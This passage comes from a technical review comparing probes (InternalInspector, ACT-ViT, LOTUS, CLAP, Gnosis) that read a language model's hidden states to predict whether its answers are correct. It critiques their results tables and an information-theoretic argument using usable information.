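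The contrastive loss uses the same right-or-wrong labels as the cross-entropy, so it gives the encoder no new information about any answer. It only changes which arrangements of the vectors training favors. Training with cross-entropy can produce any arrangement that the perceptron on top can separate, whereas the contrastive loss pushes right answers together in one place and wrong answers in another. In the published formulas, the contrastive loss is a sum over the batch and the cross-entropy is an average, so the contrastive loss would dominate in large batches.

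### A close result between the two encoders

The tests used six question sets. TriviaQA has trivia questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. CommonsenseQA and BoolQ test everyday reasoning, with yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. In SQuAD, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Accuracy here means the share of answers that the probe correctly classifies as right or wrong, with a cut-off of 0.5.

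| Dataset | CNN accuracy | Transformer accuracy | CNN ECE | Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| MMLU | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| BoolQ | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| SQuAD | 0.807 | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.791 | 0.723 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| Average | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.076 | 0.086 |

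The CNN and the Transformer each had higher accuracy on three of the six datasets, though Beigi and colleagues write that the CNN did better on most. The CNN's higher average accuracy comes from SQuAD and OpenBookQA, where it led by 4.0 and 6.8 points. The other four gaps are around two points or less, which could easily be chance. The CNN also had lower ECE on five of the six datasets, but its lead was more than 0.02 only on SQuAD.

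There are no AUROC figures, so it is unknown which encoder ranked answers better. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off doesn't show this, because it also depends on calibration. The baselines also don't include the simplest one, labelling every answer correct. Its accuracy equals the base model's, so for a base model that answers 60% of questions correctly, it would match several of the trained methods.

### The contrastive loss mattered more than the encoder

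Beigi and colleagues also trained both encoders with cross-entropy alone. SAPLMA, the perceptron from Azaria and Mitchell, was the strongest baseline.

| Dataset | SAPLMA | CNN, cross-entropy only | Transformer, cross-entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.596 | 0.627 | 0.602 |
| MMLU | 0.606 | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.575 | 0.603 | 0.633 |
| BoolQ | 0.591 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.681 |
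| OpenBookQA | 0.609 | 0.615 | 0.655 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.627 | 0.628 |

Without the contrastive loss, the CNN's scores fell by 12 to 19 points and the Transformer's by 7 to 25, which made their averages almost identical. The CNN was then at most about 4 points above SAPLMA. Its average ECE rose from 0.076 to 0.157, slightly worse than SAPLMA's 0.152.

The winner also changed on every dataset. The Transformer was ahead on TriviaQA, MMLU and BoolQ with the contrastive loss, and the CNN was ahead on those three without it. On the other three datasets the change went the other way. If local structure were the reason for the CNN's lead on SQuAD and OpenBookQA, the lead should survive a change of loss, because the states are the same. It didn't. (Noise alone would be expected to reverse about three of the six, so a clean sweep is odd, and there is no obvious explanation for it.)

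Each encoder still had a small lead over SAPLMA, averaging three points. This lead need not come from the encoders' design, because the version of SAPLMA in this comparison reads only the final layer, which Kale's results by layer showed is often a poor choice. An encoder that reads all the layers could gain three points just by having better ones available.

Results on HaluEval, a collection of answers and summaries, some of which contain invented content, also suggest that the baselines were weak. Beigi and colleagues trained the probes on 30% of the examples and tested them on the rest. InternalInspector classified 69% of the question-answering examples, 65% of the dialogues and 67% of the summaries correctly, compared with 49%, 46% and 42% for SAPLMA. Always giving the more common label would be right at least half the time, so something probably went wrong with the probe that scored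 42%.

A 16-point gain from adding a second penalty on the same labels is surprisingly large. It may be real, since a network with 11 million weights can easily overfit under cross-entropy alone, but it needs replication. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) re-tested InternalInspector's CNN on vision-language models and found that it had a slightly lower average AUROC than a perceptron that takes a single hidden state as input and was trained with plain cross-entropy.

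### Results on two other base models

On Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as LLaMA-2-7B, the CNN was more accurate than the Transformer on all six datasets, by 1.7 to 9.5 points. The contrastive loss added 5 to 12 points to the CNN's accuracy. Even without it, the CNN scored 7 to 20 points above SAPLMA, so most of the gain over SAPLMA on this model did not come from the loss. It is unclear how much of the gain came from convolution, because Beigi and colleagues give no results for the Transformer without the contrastive loss. On GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the CNN was more accurate on five datasets and the Transformer was more accurate on BoolQ.

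However, some of the numbers for these models are hard to believe. On GPT2-XL, the CNN's accuracy is between 41% and 52%. When the CNN reads only the first five layers of Mistral, its accuracy is between 7% and 18%. Reversing every prediction of that probe would give an accuracy of 82% to 93% and beat the full InternalInspector on all six datasets. Either these figures aren't ordinary accuracies on a two-way decision, or something went wrong. The CNN's clear lead on Mistral comes from the same set of results, so it may also be unreliable.

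### Which states and layers carried the signal

Back on LLaMA-2-7B, Beigi and colleagues retrained the CNN with some of the three channels left out.

| States | TriviaQA | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ | SQuAD | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.791 |
| Feed-forward + attention | 0.711 | 0.775 | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.771 | 0.719 |
| Feed-forward + hidden | 0.724 | 0.767 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.628 | 0.615 |
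| Attention + hidden | 0.613 | 0.673 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.759 | 0.727 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.615 | 0.577 |
| Attention only | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.602 | 0.592 | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Hidden only | 0.627 | 0.641 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.635 |

Feed-forward outputs were the most useful single kind of internal state on the factual and commonsense questions, while attention outputs were the most useful on SQuAD and OpenBookQA, which Beigi and colleagues class as reading comprehension. They connect this with evidence that feed-forward layers store facts and attention gathers information from the text. The gaps of 11 to 20 points on the factual and reading questions are large enough to suggest a real difference between the tasks.

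The combinations are stranger. Anyone who has the hidden states and the feed-forward outputs can work out the attention outputs by rearranging the base model's layer update:

a(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) − m(l).

Except at the first layer, and apart from rounding, the third channel (attention outputs) is redundant. It equals a layer's hidden state minus the previous layer's hidden state and the layer's own feed-forward output. This subtraction is easy for a convolution because the three numbers are in the same column, in the same row or the one above it, and the weights are 1, −1 and −1. But on SQuAD the CNN reached 0.628 with hidden states and feed-forward outputs, 0.728 with attention outputs alone and 0.807 with all three, so it evidently did not learn the subtraction. A probe can therefore gain 18 points from numbers that it could have calculated from its existing input.

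To test the effect of depth, Beigi and colleagues gave the CNN only layers 0 to 4, 13 to 17 or 27 to 31. On the three datasets tested with LLaMA-2-7B, the middle group was generally the best, and using all the layers was better still. But on Mistral the deep group beat the middle one on three of six datasets, and on GPT2-XL the last five layers beat the middle ones on all six, though these results come from the same doubtful set of numbers. The test also puts the five-layer groups at a disadvantage, because their five-row grid shrinks to a single row after three halvings, which leaves the later stages of ResNet-18 nothing to combine across layers.

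The amount of training data had a larger effect than the choice of encoder. When Beigi and colleagues cut the training set to 60% of its full size, the CNN's accuracy fell by 6.5 to 14 points. Even the last 10% of the data raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 0.748 to 0.791.

### Do internal states add information about correctness?

Beigi and colleagues' proof that the states Θ reveal something about correctness C beyond the question X and the answer Y, I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε, has two steps. Let K be the true answer. By assumption, the states reveal at least Δ more about K than the written answer does. Having the written answer as well as the states can't reduce what one knows about K, and therefore

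I(Θ; K | X, Y) ≥ Δ.

Some of this information about K may be unrelated to correctness, but that part is at most ε, the uncertainty about K that remains once we know whether the written answer is correct. The rest, at least Δ − ε, must be about correctness.

The algebra is right, but the text determines a fixed base model's states, so the left side of the inequality is zero and Δ cannot be larger than ε. Also, if every question has one true answer, the question determines K, so Δ is zero whatever the base model has learned. In Shannon's theory of information, what matters is whether the answer could vary once the question is given, not whether anyone knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut. Sampling answers at random makes no difference, because the observer has the written answer, which contains the randomness.

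A probe is trained and used on one model, whose weights never change, so the states vary only because the text varies. The inequality could hold if the base model's weights were treated as unknown, because an observer with only the text would then learn something from the states about what the model learned in training.

A longer calculation in the appendix has a separate flaw. It assumes that half the answers are right and gives an entropy of log 2, meaning complete uncertainty about correctness, for someone who has seen the question and answer. A half-right dataset implies that much uncertainty only for someone who has seen neither. For example, someone who knows that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford is certain that the answer "New Haven" is wrong.

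*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts give different hidden states, so in principle one can recover the prompt from the states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all the conditions for the proof. The text and the states therefore contain the same information in Shannon's sense.

### Usable information

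The repair is to measure what a limited observer can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by choosing a family V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach without seeing an input, and H_V(C | R) the lowest it can reach when it sees R. The usable information in R about C, or V-information, is the difference:

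I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | R).

If V contains every possible function, this measure is the same as Shannon's. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as the plain text for anyone who could in principle break the code. A reader of ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

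A small case shows how this works for a probe. Suppose the text comes down to two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, all four combinations are equally common, and an answer is right exactly when the two are equal. A linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can do no better than a confidence of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero. Now let the base model compute one more coordinate, the product x₁x₂. The formula

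1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂

equals 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and it is linear in the three coordinates. A linear probe can now separate the answers perfectly, and the usable information is one full bit. The Shannon information was one bit all along.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to what a representation adds to a baseline B:

I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, R).

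Researchers can estimate it by training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B and the representation R together, then comparing their cross-entropy on new data. Comparing a probe on R alone with a probe on B alone isn't enough, because R may be worse overall and still supply something that B lacks. When B is the question and answer, a version of Beigi and colleagues' claim can be true, namely that the states make information about correctness easier for a probe of limited power to use. The same reasoning explains how the redundant attention channel could help the CNN. The channel added no information in Shannon's sense, but it saved the CNN a step that the network had failed to learn.

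On this view, a CNN and a Transformer are two different families V, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes something. This only partly explains differences between architectures, because V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, not on how many examples training needs to find it. Large CNNs and Transformers can each represent a huge range of functions, so with a few thousand labelled answers, a difference between them may well reflect which one needs fewer examples to learn.

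### How much the states add in practice

How much hidden states add to the text depends heavily on which classifier reads the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted whether a model's reasoning would succeed from its first step. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than that of a classifier that counts words and short phrases in the same step. The paper interprets such a gap as information "present in hidden states but absent from text". This is the same mistake as before, because a classifier that counts words can't check a line of algebra. The gap shows how little such a classifier can get out of the text.

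Hidden states have a smaller advantage over the text when a better classifier reads the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding the hidden states to a few surface features of the text raised the AUROC by 0.243. The hidden states were only 0.118 ahead of a word-counting classifier, and across questions they did not beat every text-based method in the study. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a small Transformer on the hidden states of two reasoning models as they worked through hard mathematics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, gave 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe to those features improved on the features alone, but the probe's own lead over them was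 below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count.

A strong enough model may not need access to another model's internal states to predict whether that model's answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct. Qwen, the stronger of the two, predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did.

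*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that Hewitt and colleagues recommend, but it measures the gain in AUROC rather than cross-entropy. Its baseline combines the prompt, the answer, surface features such as length, the base model's token probabilities, and the agreement among the base model's repeated samples. This baseline is stricter than the text alone because the token probabilities are computed from the hidden states. The paper then adds the score of a linear probe on a layer 70% of the way up the model.

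| Base model and task | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

In the open-ended task, the base model had to name the catalogue number of a computer-security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if the number did not exist. The hidden states alone reached AUROCs above 0.9 but added almost nothing to the baseline. On Qwen, the answer's catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left hardly any room for improvement. The gain from hidden states was clearer on multiple-choice questions. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also got the explanation that Llama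 had written with its choice. Qwen's gain barely changed, because Qwen usually wrote only a letter.

Li and colleagues also changed the probe while keeping the states and the baseline the same. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a linear probe added 0.029 to the AUROC and a method based on decision trees added 0.023. A perceptron added only 0.0045, which is not clearly different from zero, even though it can represent everything the linear probe can.

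## What does a Transformer gain by reading every layer and token?

InternalInspector reads every layer but only one token, while attention pooling reads every token but only one layer, so either can miss a signal elsewhere in the activation tensor. ACT-ViT, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, reads layers and tokens together with a Vision Transformer, a kind of Transformer first built for images. In most tests it ranked answers better than a probe on a single hidden state, usually by a few points of AUROC. It is less clear how much attention contributed to that gain, or whether locality contributed at all.

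### The best position differs between base models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues first made heatmaps of how well a separate linear probe performs at each combination of layer and token, using only the first three and last three tokens of each answer. The heatmaps cover five datasets and three instruction-tuned models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

On Movies, a set of questions about which actor played a role, the best position for Mistral was the first token of the answer at layer 14. For Llama and Qwen, that position was about 7 points worse than each model's best position, which was near the end of the answer, in the middle layers for Llama and the last layers for Qwen.

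Always reading the last token would have been safer on Movies, where it lowered AUROC by less than a point even on Mistral. The drop would have been larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. There, a probe on Mistral's first token had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.779 for a probe on its last token.

It is a little surprising that the first token does so well, since its hidden state depends only on the question and the first word or fragment of the answer. Unless that fragment reveals the answer, a probe there is estimating something close to P(IK). So probes on these datasets are probably detecting partly how hard the question is.

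### How ACT-ViT works

Take an answer of 60 tokens from Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 hidden coordinates. With one of the settings that Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried, its activation tensor changes shape as follows:

| Step | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the answer | 32 × 60 × 4,096 | 7,864,320 |
| Fill up to 100 tokens | 32 × 100 × 4,096 | 13,107,200 |
| Max-pool the layers | 8 × 100 × 4,096 | 3,276,800 |
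| Apply the linear adapter | 8 × 100 × 128 | 102,400 |
| Cut into patches | 100 × 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Shorten each patch | 100 × 128 | 12,800 |

The first step pads answers shorter than 100 tokens with zeros and cuts longer ones off after 100 tokens. Max-pooling then takes the highest value of each coordinate over four consecutive layers. If coordinate 1,700 is 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 at layers 9 to 12 of some token, the pooled value is 0.8. Large negative values such as the −1.2 disappear. Different coordinates may take their highest values from different layers, so the pooled vector usually matches no hidden state that the base model computed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may discard useful signals.

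The linear adapter is a learned matrix W with 4,096 rows and 128 columns. ACT-ViT multiplies the pooled vector at each of the 800 positions by the same W, which assumes that a coordinate means roughly the same thing at every layer and token. This is plausible within one base model because each layer adds to the same running sum. Each base model gets its own adapter because the assumption is not plausible across models.

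ACT-ViT treats hidden coordinates as channels, whereas InternalInspector's CNN treats them as one side of the image. ACT-ViT's adapter mixes all 4,096 coordinates at once, so their arbitrary order has no effect. Shuffling them the same way for every answer would leave the output unchanged if the rows of W were shuffled to match. Any locality in ACT-ViT is therefore only between neighbouring layers and tokens.

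Next, ACT-ViT cuts the 8-by-100 grid into patches. A patch of four pooled layers by two tokens holds 4 × 2 × 128 = 1,024 numbers, and the grid has 2 × 50 = 100 such patches. The network adds a learned code for each position inside the patch, and a shared linear layer reduces the patch to 128 numbers. A second code marks the patch's place in the grid. Transformer blocks then apply self-attention across all the patches, so information from a middle layer at the first token can combine directly with that from the last layer at the final token. A classifier turns the result into a confidence estimate.

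### Results on 15 pairs of base model and dataset

Besides Movies and HotpotQA, the tests used TriviaQA, IMDB (where the base model judges whether a film review is positive), and a version of HotpotQA that supplies the documents. Each pair of base model and dataset had about 8,000 answers for training, 2,000 for validation and up to 10,000 for testing.

The main baseline is a logistic regression on one hidden state, with the layer and token chosen using the validation answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained a perceptron on the pooled tensor. In the table of AUROCs below, the first three probes were each trained on only one pair, while the last column shows ACT-ViT trained on all 15 pairs together.

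| Base model and dataset | Selected probe | Perceptron | ACT-ViT, one pair | ACT-ViT, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Mistral, Movies | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA with documents | 0.668 | 0.595 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
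| Llama, Movies | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Llama, HotpotQA with documents | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.700 | 0.723 |
| Llama, IMDB | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| Qwen, Movies | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA with documents | 0.750 | 0.726 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
| Qwen, IMDB | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
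| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.792 | 0.844 | 0.855 |

ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 model-dataset pairs, beat the best earlier method on 14 of them. The difference ranged from −0.58 points (Mistral on IMDB) to +7.05 points (Qwen on HotpotQA) and averaged 2.8. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain most of these gains, because the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.63 points.

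But this version had far more training data than the probes, so the fairer comparison is with ACT-ViT trained on one pair. It beat the selected probe on 11 of 15 pairs, lost by one point or less on the other four, and led by 1.9 points on average. Part of that lead comes from an unlucky selection for Mistral on HotpotQA, where the token position chosen on the validation answers scored 0.799 on the test answers and the first token would have scored 0.827. If each probe used the token position that scored best on the test answers, ACT-ViT's average lead would be 1.7 points, and it would still win on 11 pairs.

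The gains were largest on questions the base model had to answer from memory, averaging 4.3 points on HotpotQA without documents and 3.5 on TriviaQA. The average gain was 0.4 points on IMDB, where the selected probe already scored above 0.93, and zero on HotpotQA with documents.

### More input alone did not help

The perceptron read every token position and a pooled version of every layer, but it did worse than the selected probe on 14 of 15 pairs, by 3.3 points on average. It also did worse than the one-pair ACT-ViT on all 15 pairs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues take this as evidence that treating the tensor like an image is an effective inductive bias.

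The perceptron was at a large disadvantage, however, because it takes all 3,276,800 pooled numbers as one long vector. A first layer of 128 units therefore needs about 419 million weights, which training has to fit to 8,000 answers. ACT-ViT's adapter needs only 524,288 weights because it uses the same ones at all 800 positions. A probe could also share weights without using locality, by applying one adapter at every position and averaging the results, which would ignore the order of layers and tokens.

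A fairer comparison would give the perceptron a smaller summary of the tensor. For example, the simplest of the five probes that Salehmohamed and colleagues compared on LLaMA-2-7B first averages all the hidden states into a single vector. *ActMap* tested perceptrons on a more detailed summary of 49,152 numbers. For each layer, it averages the hidden coordinates in 128 groups and computes twelve statistics of each average over the answer's tokens, such as the mean over each quarter of the answer. On TriviaQA answers from Qwen3-8B, a Vision Transformer reading this summary had an AUROC of 0.886, a perceptron with as many weights had 0.892, and logistic regression had 0.877. The perceptron's poor result on the pooled tensor was therefore probably due to the number of inputs, not the lack of attention.

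ACT-ViT can assume some locality by grouping neighbouring layers and tokens into patches before applying attention. But Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried one-by-one patches, which group nothing, and used only that size when testing on datasets missing from training. They do not report which size performed best in the main comparison. With one-by-one patches, ACT-ViT applies self-attention to 800 vectors with position codes, and would have to learn from the data that neighbouring vectors are related.

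Max-pooling over neighbouring layers is also a local operation. In a separate test on Qwen and HotpotQA, Bar-Shalom and colleagues pooled down to 4 layers by 20 tokens. AUROC fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86, still well above the selected probe's 0.81. Neighbouring positions may therefore hold much the same information, a mild form of locality, but merging random layers and tokens might have worked equally well.

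The main comparison includes no convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether a convolution over layers and tokens would do better or worse than attention. A simple way to test whether locality matters would be to shuffle the layers and tokens in the same way for every answer before pooling, then retrain. If AUROC stayed the same, the order of layers and tokens would not explain ACT-ViT's success.

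### Two independent tests of ACT-ViT

Two other groups have since used ACT-ViT as a baseline for smaller methods. *ActMap* tried all 24 published combinations of ACT-ViT's settings for each of 12 pairs of base model and task. The tasks were two sets of factual questions, school mathematics and news summaries. ACT-ViT's average AUROC was 0.823, and the average for the smaller method, the Vision Transformer that reads the 49,152-number summary, was 0.825. ACT-ViT was better on five pairs and the smaller method on seven. ACT-ViT's average ECE was higher, at 0.091 compared with 0.063, but both figures are for raw outputs, and rescaling might narrow the gap.

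Sharma and colleagues compared ACT-ViT with their own method, LOTUS, on two base models and four question sets, with ten sampled answers to each question. LOTUS ignores token order. For each coordinate at nine middle layers, it records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles across the answer's tokens, plus the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. A linear projection learned without labels compresses these values to 896 numbers, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classifies the answer.

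LOTUS had the higher AUROC in six of eight cases, but two of those leads were below 0.2 points. ACT-ViT scored higher on TriviaQA with both base models, by 1.1 and 3.1 points. TriviaQA was by far the largest dataset, with 99,600 answers per base model, so ACT-ViT may need more examples. Sharma and colleagues ran ACT-ViT with a single fixed configuration and reduced the token axis to 20 positions because the answers were short.

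Adding token order to LOTUS by dividing each answer into consecutive segments raised AUROC by at most 0.37 points. For short factual answers, token order therefore seems to matter very little once the probe has a good summary of the tokens.

These tests also partly address the concern about question difficulty. When Sharma and colleagues computed AUROC within each question, ACT-ViT scored between 0.785 and 0.835 on the four combinations of base model and dataset they report, so it can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

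They put all ten answers to each question in either the training set or the test set. When they instead split a question's answers across both sets, the AUROC of the trained methods rose by up to 13 points, because a probe could recognise questions it had seen in training. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used one answer per question, so their results should not have this problem.

### Run time and storage

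Scoring an answer with ACT-ViT takes almost no time once the hidden states are available. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured about 0.01 milliseconds per answer, and *ActMap* reports 0.066 milliseconds. Training on one pair took 10 to 27 minutes on a single graphics card, while the search over linear probes took 2 to 6 minutes. Training on all 15 pairs together took less than three hours.

Storage is a larger problem. *ActMap* reports that the pooled tensors of 38,000 TriviaQA answers take up 235 GiB, compared with 3.5 GiB for the smaller summaries. An operator who only scores answers as they come in can discard each tensor afterwards, but anyone who wants to retrain the probe has to keep the tensors or recompute them.

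### Moving a probe to another base model

A linear probe trained on Llama does not work on Qwen, because the hidden states have different lengths and their coordinates have different meanings. ACT-ViT addresses this with adapters. The part of the network after the adapter can be the same for all base models, so that part can learn from all their answers.

Training ACT-ViT on all 15 pairs together improved it on 12 of them, and the average gain over all 15 was 1.1 points. The perceptron, which has no adapters, gained only 0.2 points from the same change. It is uncertain how much the other base models contributed, because joint training also added four more datasets from the same base model. Training on all five datasets from one base model would have separated the two effects, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not report that test.

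They tested transfer more directly by leaving out one base model at a time. They trained ACT-ViT on the ten pairs from the other two models, froze everything except the adapter, and trained a new adapter on labelled answers from the third. The adapted model beat the best baseline on 13 of 15 pairs, with differences ranging from −1.30 to +6.70 points. Its average AUROC was 0.847, about the same as the 0.844 for ACT-ViT trained from scratch on each pair.

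Frasca interprets this as a sign that the frozen part had learned patterns of truthfulness common to different language models. The new adapter may also explain the result, since it has over half a million weights and trained on as many labelled answers as the baselines did. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not report results for a frozen Transformer with random weights, which might also do decently behind such an adapter. They do have some evidence that the earlier training matters. When that training had included the base model (Mistral) but not the dataset (HotpotQA), adjusting the adapter on 1,000 answers was enough to beat a linear probe trained on 10,000.

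Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence for a common signal, because their transfer needs no correctness labels from the new model. They trained LOTUS on one base model and fitted a linear map from the second model's 896 numbers to the first model's, using unlabeled paired answers. With this map, the first model's classifier reached AUROCs between 0.773 and 0.874 on the second model, 1.8 to 6.0 points below a classifier trained on that model directly. Without the map, it scored between 0.444 and 0.637.

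The map is needed even when the inputs have the same shape. The summaries in *ActMap* have the same dimensions for every base model, but a classifier trained on two models had an average AUROC of only 0.510 on a third. Even moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B gave only 0.520.

### Attention across layers at the last token

Reading every token may be less important than reading every layer. *ActMap* tested a version of its summary that covers only the end of the answer, at all layers. This version had an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.886 for the full version, and the two scored 0.704 and 0.705 on news summaries of up to 384 tokens. A single average of the final layer's states reached only 0.754 on TriviaQA. The end of the answer may be nearly sufficient because the base model's attention has already carried most of the signal to the last token.

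*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* describes CLAP, a probe that applies attention to the last token's hidden states from every layer. For a base model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per state, CLAP shortens each state to 128 numbers with the same learned linear map. It puts an additional learned vector in front and runs the 33 vectors through one or two layers of self-attention. The additional vector gathers information from all 32 states, with attention weights that can differ from answer to answer, and a linear classifier converts it into a confidence. With two attention layers, CLAP has about 1.1 million parameters.

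CLAP's main baselines were a linear probe and a perceptron on the final layer. The AUROCs below are averages over TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several steps of reasoning). The average for Llama-3.1-8B excludes Natural Questions.

| Base model | Linear probe | Perceptron | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
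| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP was the best of the three on every model, but its lead over the linear probe was only 0.1 to 2.5 points. On Gemma-2B, a linear probe on the output of one well-chosen attention head did slightly better than CLAP (0.735). On Llama-3.1-8B, a score based on next-token probabilities also did slightly better than CLAP (0.697). A linear probe on a better layer than the final one might have closed some of the remaining gaps.

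The paper's comparison of designs suggests that attention wasn't the reason for the gains. One alternative shortens the 32 states in the same way, joins them end to end and applies a linear classifier, which amounts to a linear probe on all layers at once. On Llama-7B, its AUROC was 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, slightly better than CLAP's 0.820 and 0.866. A linear probe on the final layer had 0.820 and 0.859. Reading all the layers therefore raised AUROC by about 0.01, and attention added nothing to that.

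Another alternative, taking the highest value of each coordinate over all 32 layers, did much worse, with 0.774 and 0.829. ACT-ViT pools over groups of only four layers, which discards fewer values but may still lose some signal in the same way.

The paper's evidence for attention comes mainly from tests on questions unlike the training questions. The probes trained on TriviaQA or Natural Questions and then judged answers about which country a city is in. CLAP's AUROCs were 0.574 and 0.558, compared with 0.568 and 0.544 for the linear classifier of similar size. All four figures are close to chance, and the differences are within the spread between training runs.

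A comparison with attention pooling on Gemma-2B is more favourable to CLAP. The pooling probe, which read 20 tokens at its best layer, scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.777 against 0.763), but CLAP scored higher on the city questions (0.790 against 0.723). Both probes varied by about 4 points between runs on the city questions, so an advantage from reading layers rather than tokens is plausible but not certain.

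The order of the training data made a much larger difference. For tests on several sampled answers per question, the paper compared random batches with batches that kept all answers to a question together. On Llama-7B, keeping them together raised the linear probe's average AUROC from 0.775 to 0.888 and CLAP's from 0.813 to 0.899. The gains were similar for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, but almost zero for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

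## What do convolution and attention each contribute when they are combined?

The best available evidence on what convolution and attention each add comes from ablations in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025). They built a probe called Gnosis that combines the two, then retrained it with one part at a time removed or replaced. InternalInspector and ACT-ViT provide weaker evidence, because InternalInspector used either a convolutional network or a Transformer, and the main tests of ACT-ViT included no convolutional network.

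Self-attention over the tokens added more than convolution over the tokens. Convolution across the base model's attention heads also helped a great deal, but a Transformer in its place did equally well, so locality is unlikely to explain the gain.

Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and two branches. One branch processes the hidden states of every token in the prompt and answer, using only the final layer. The other processes attention maps, which record how much each token attended to each earlier one.

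### The hidden-state branch

A learned linear map first shortens each hidden state to 192 numbers. Pooling then resizes the text to 192 positions, whatever its length. In a text of 12,000 tokens, each position summarises about 62 tokens. A text of 50 tokens is stretched instead, so neighbouring positions blend the same few states. Adjacency therefore means something quite different in a long mathematical solution than in a short trivia answer.

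Next come dilated convolutions along the token axis. Dilation spreads out the entries that a window reads:

y(i) = w₁x(i−d) + w₂x(i) + w₃x(i+d).

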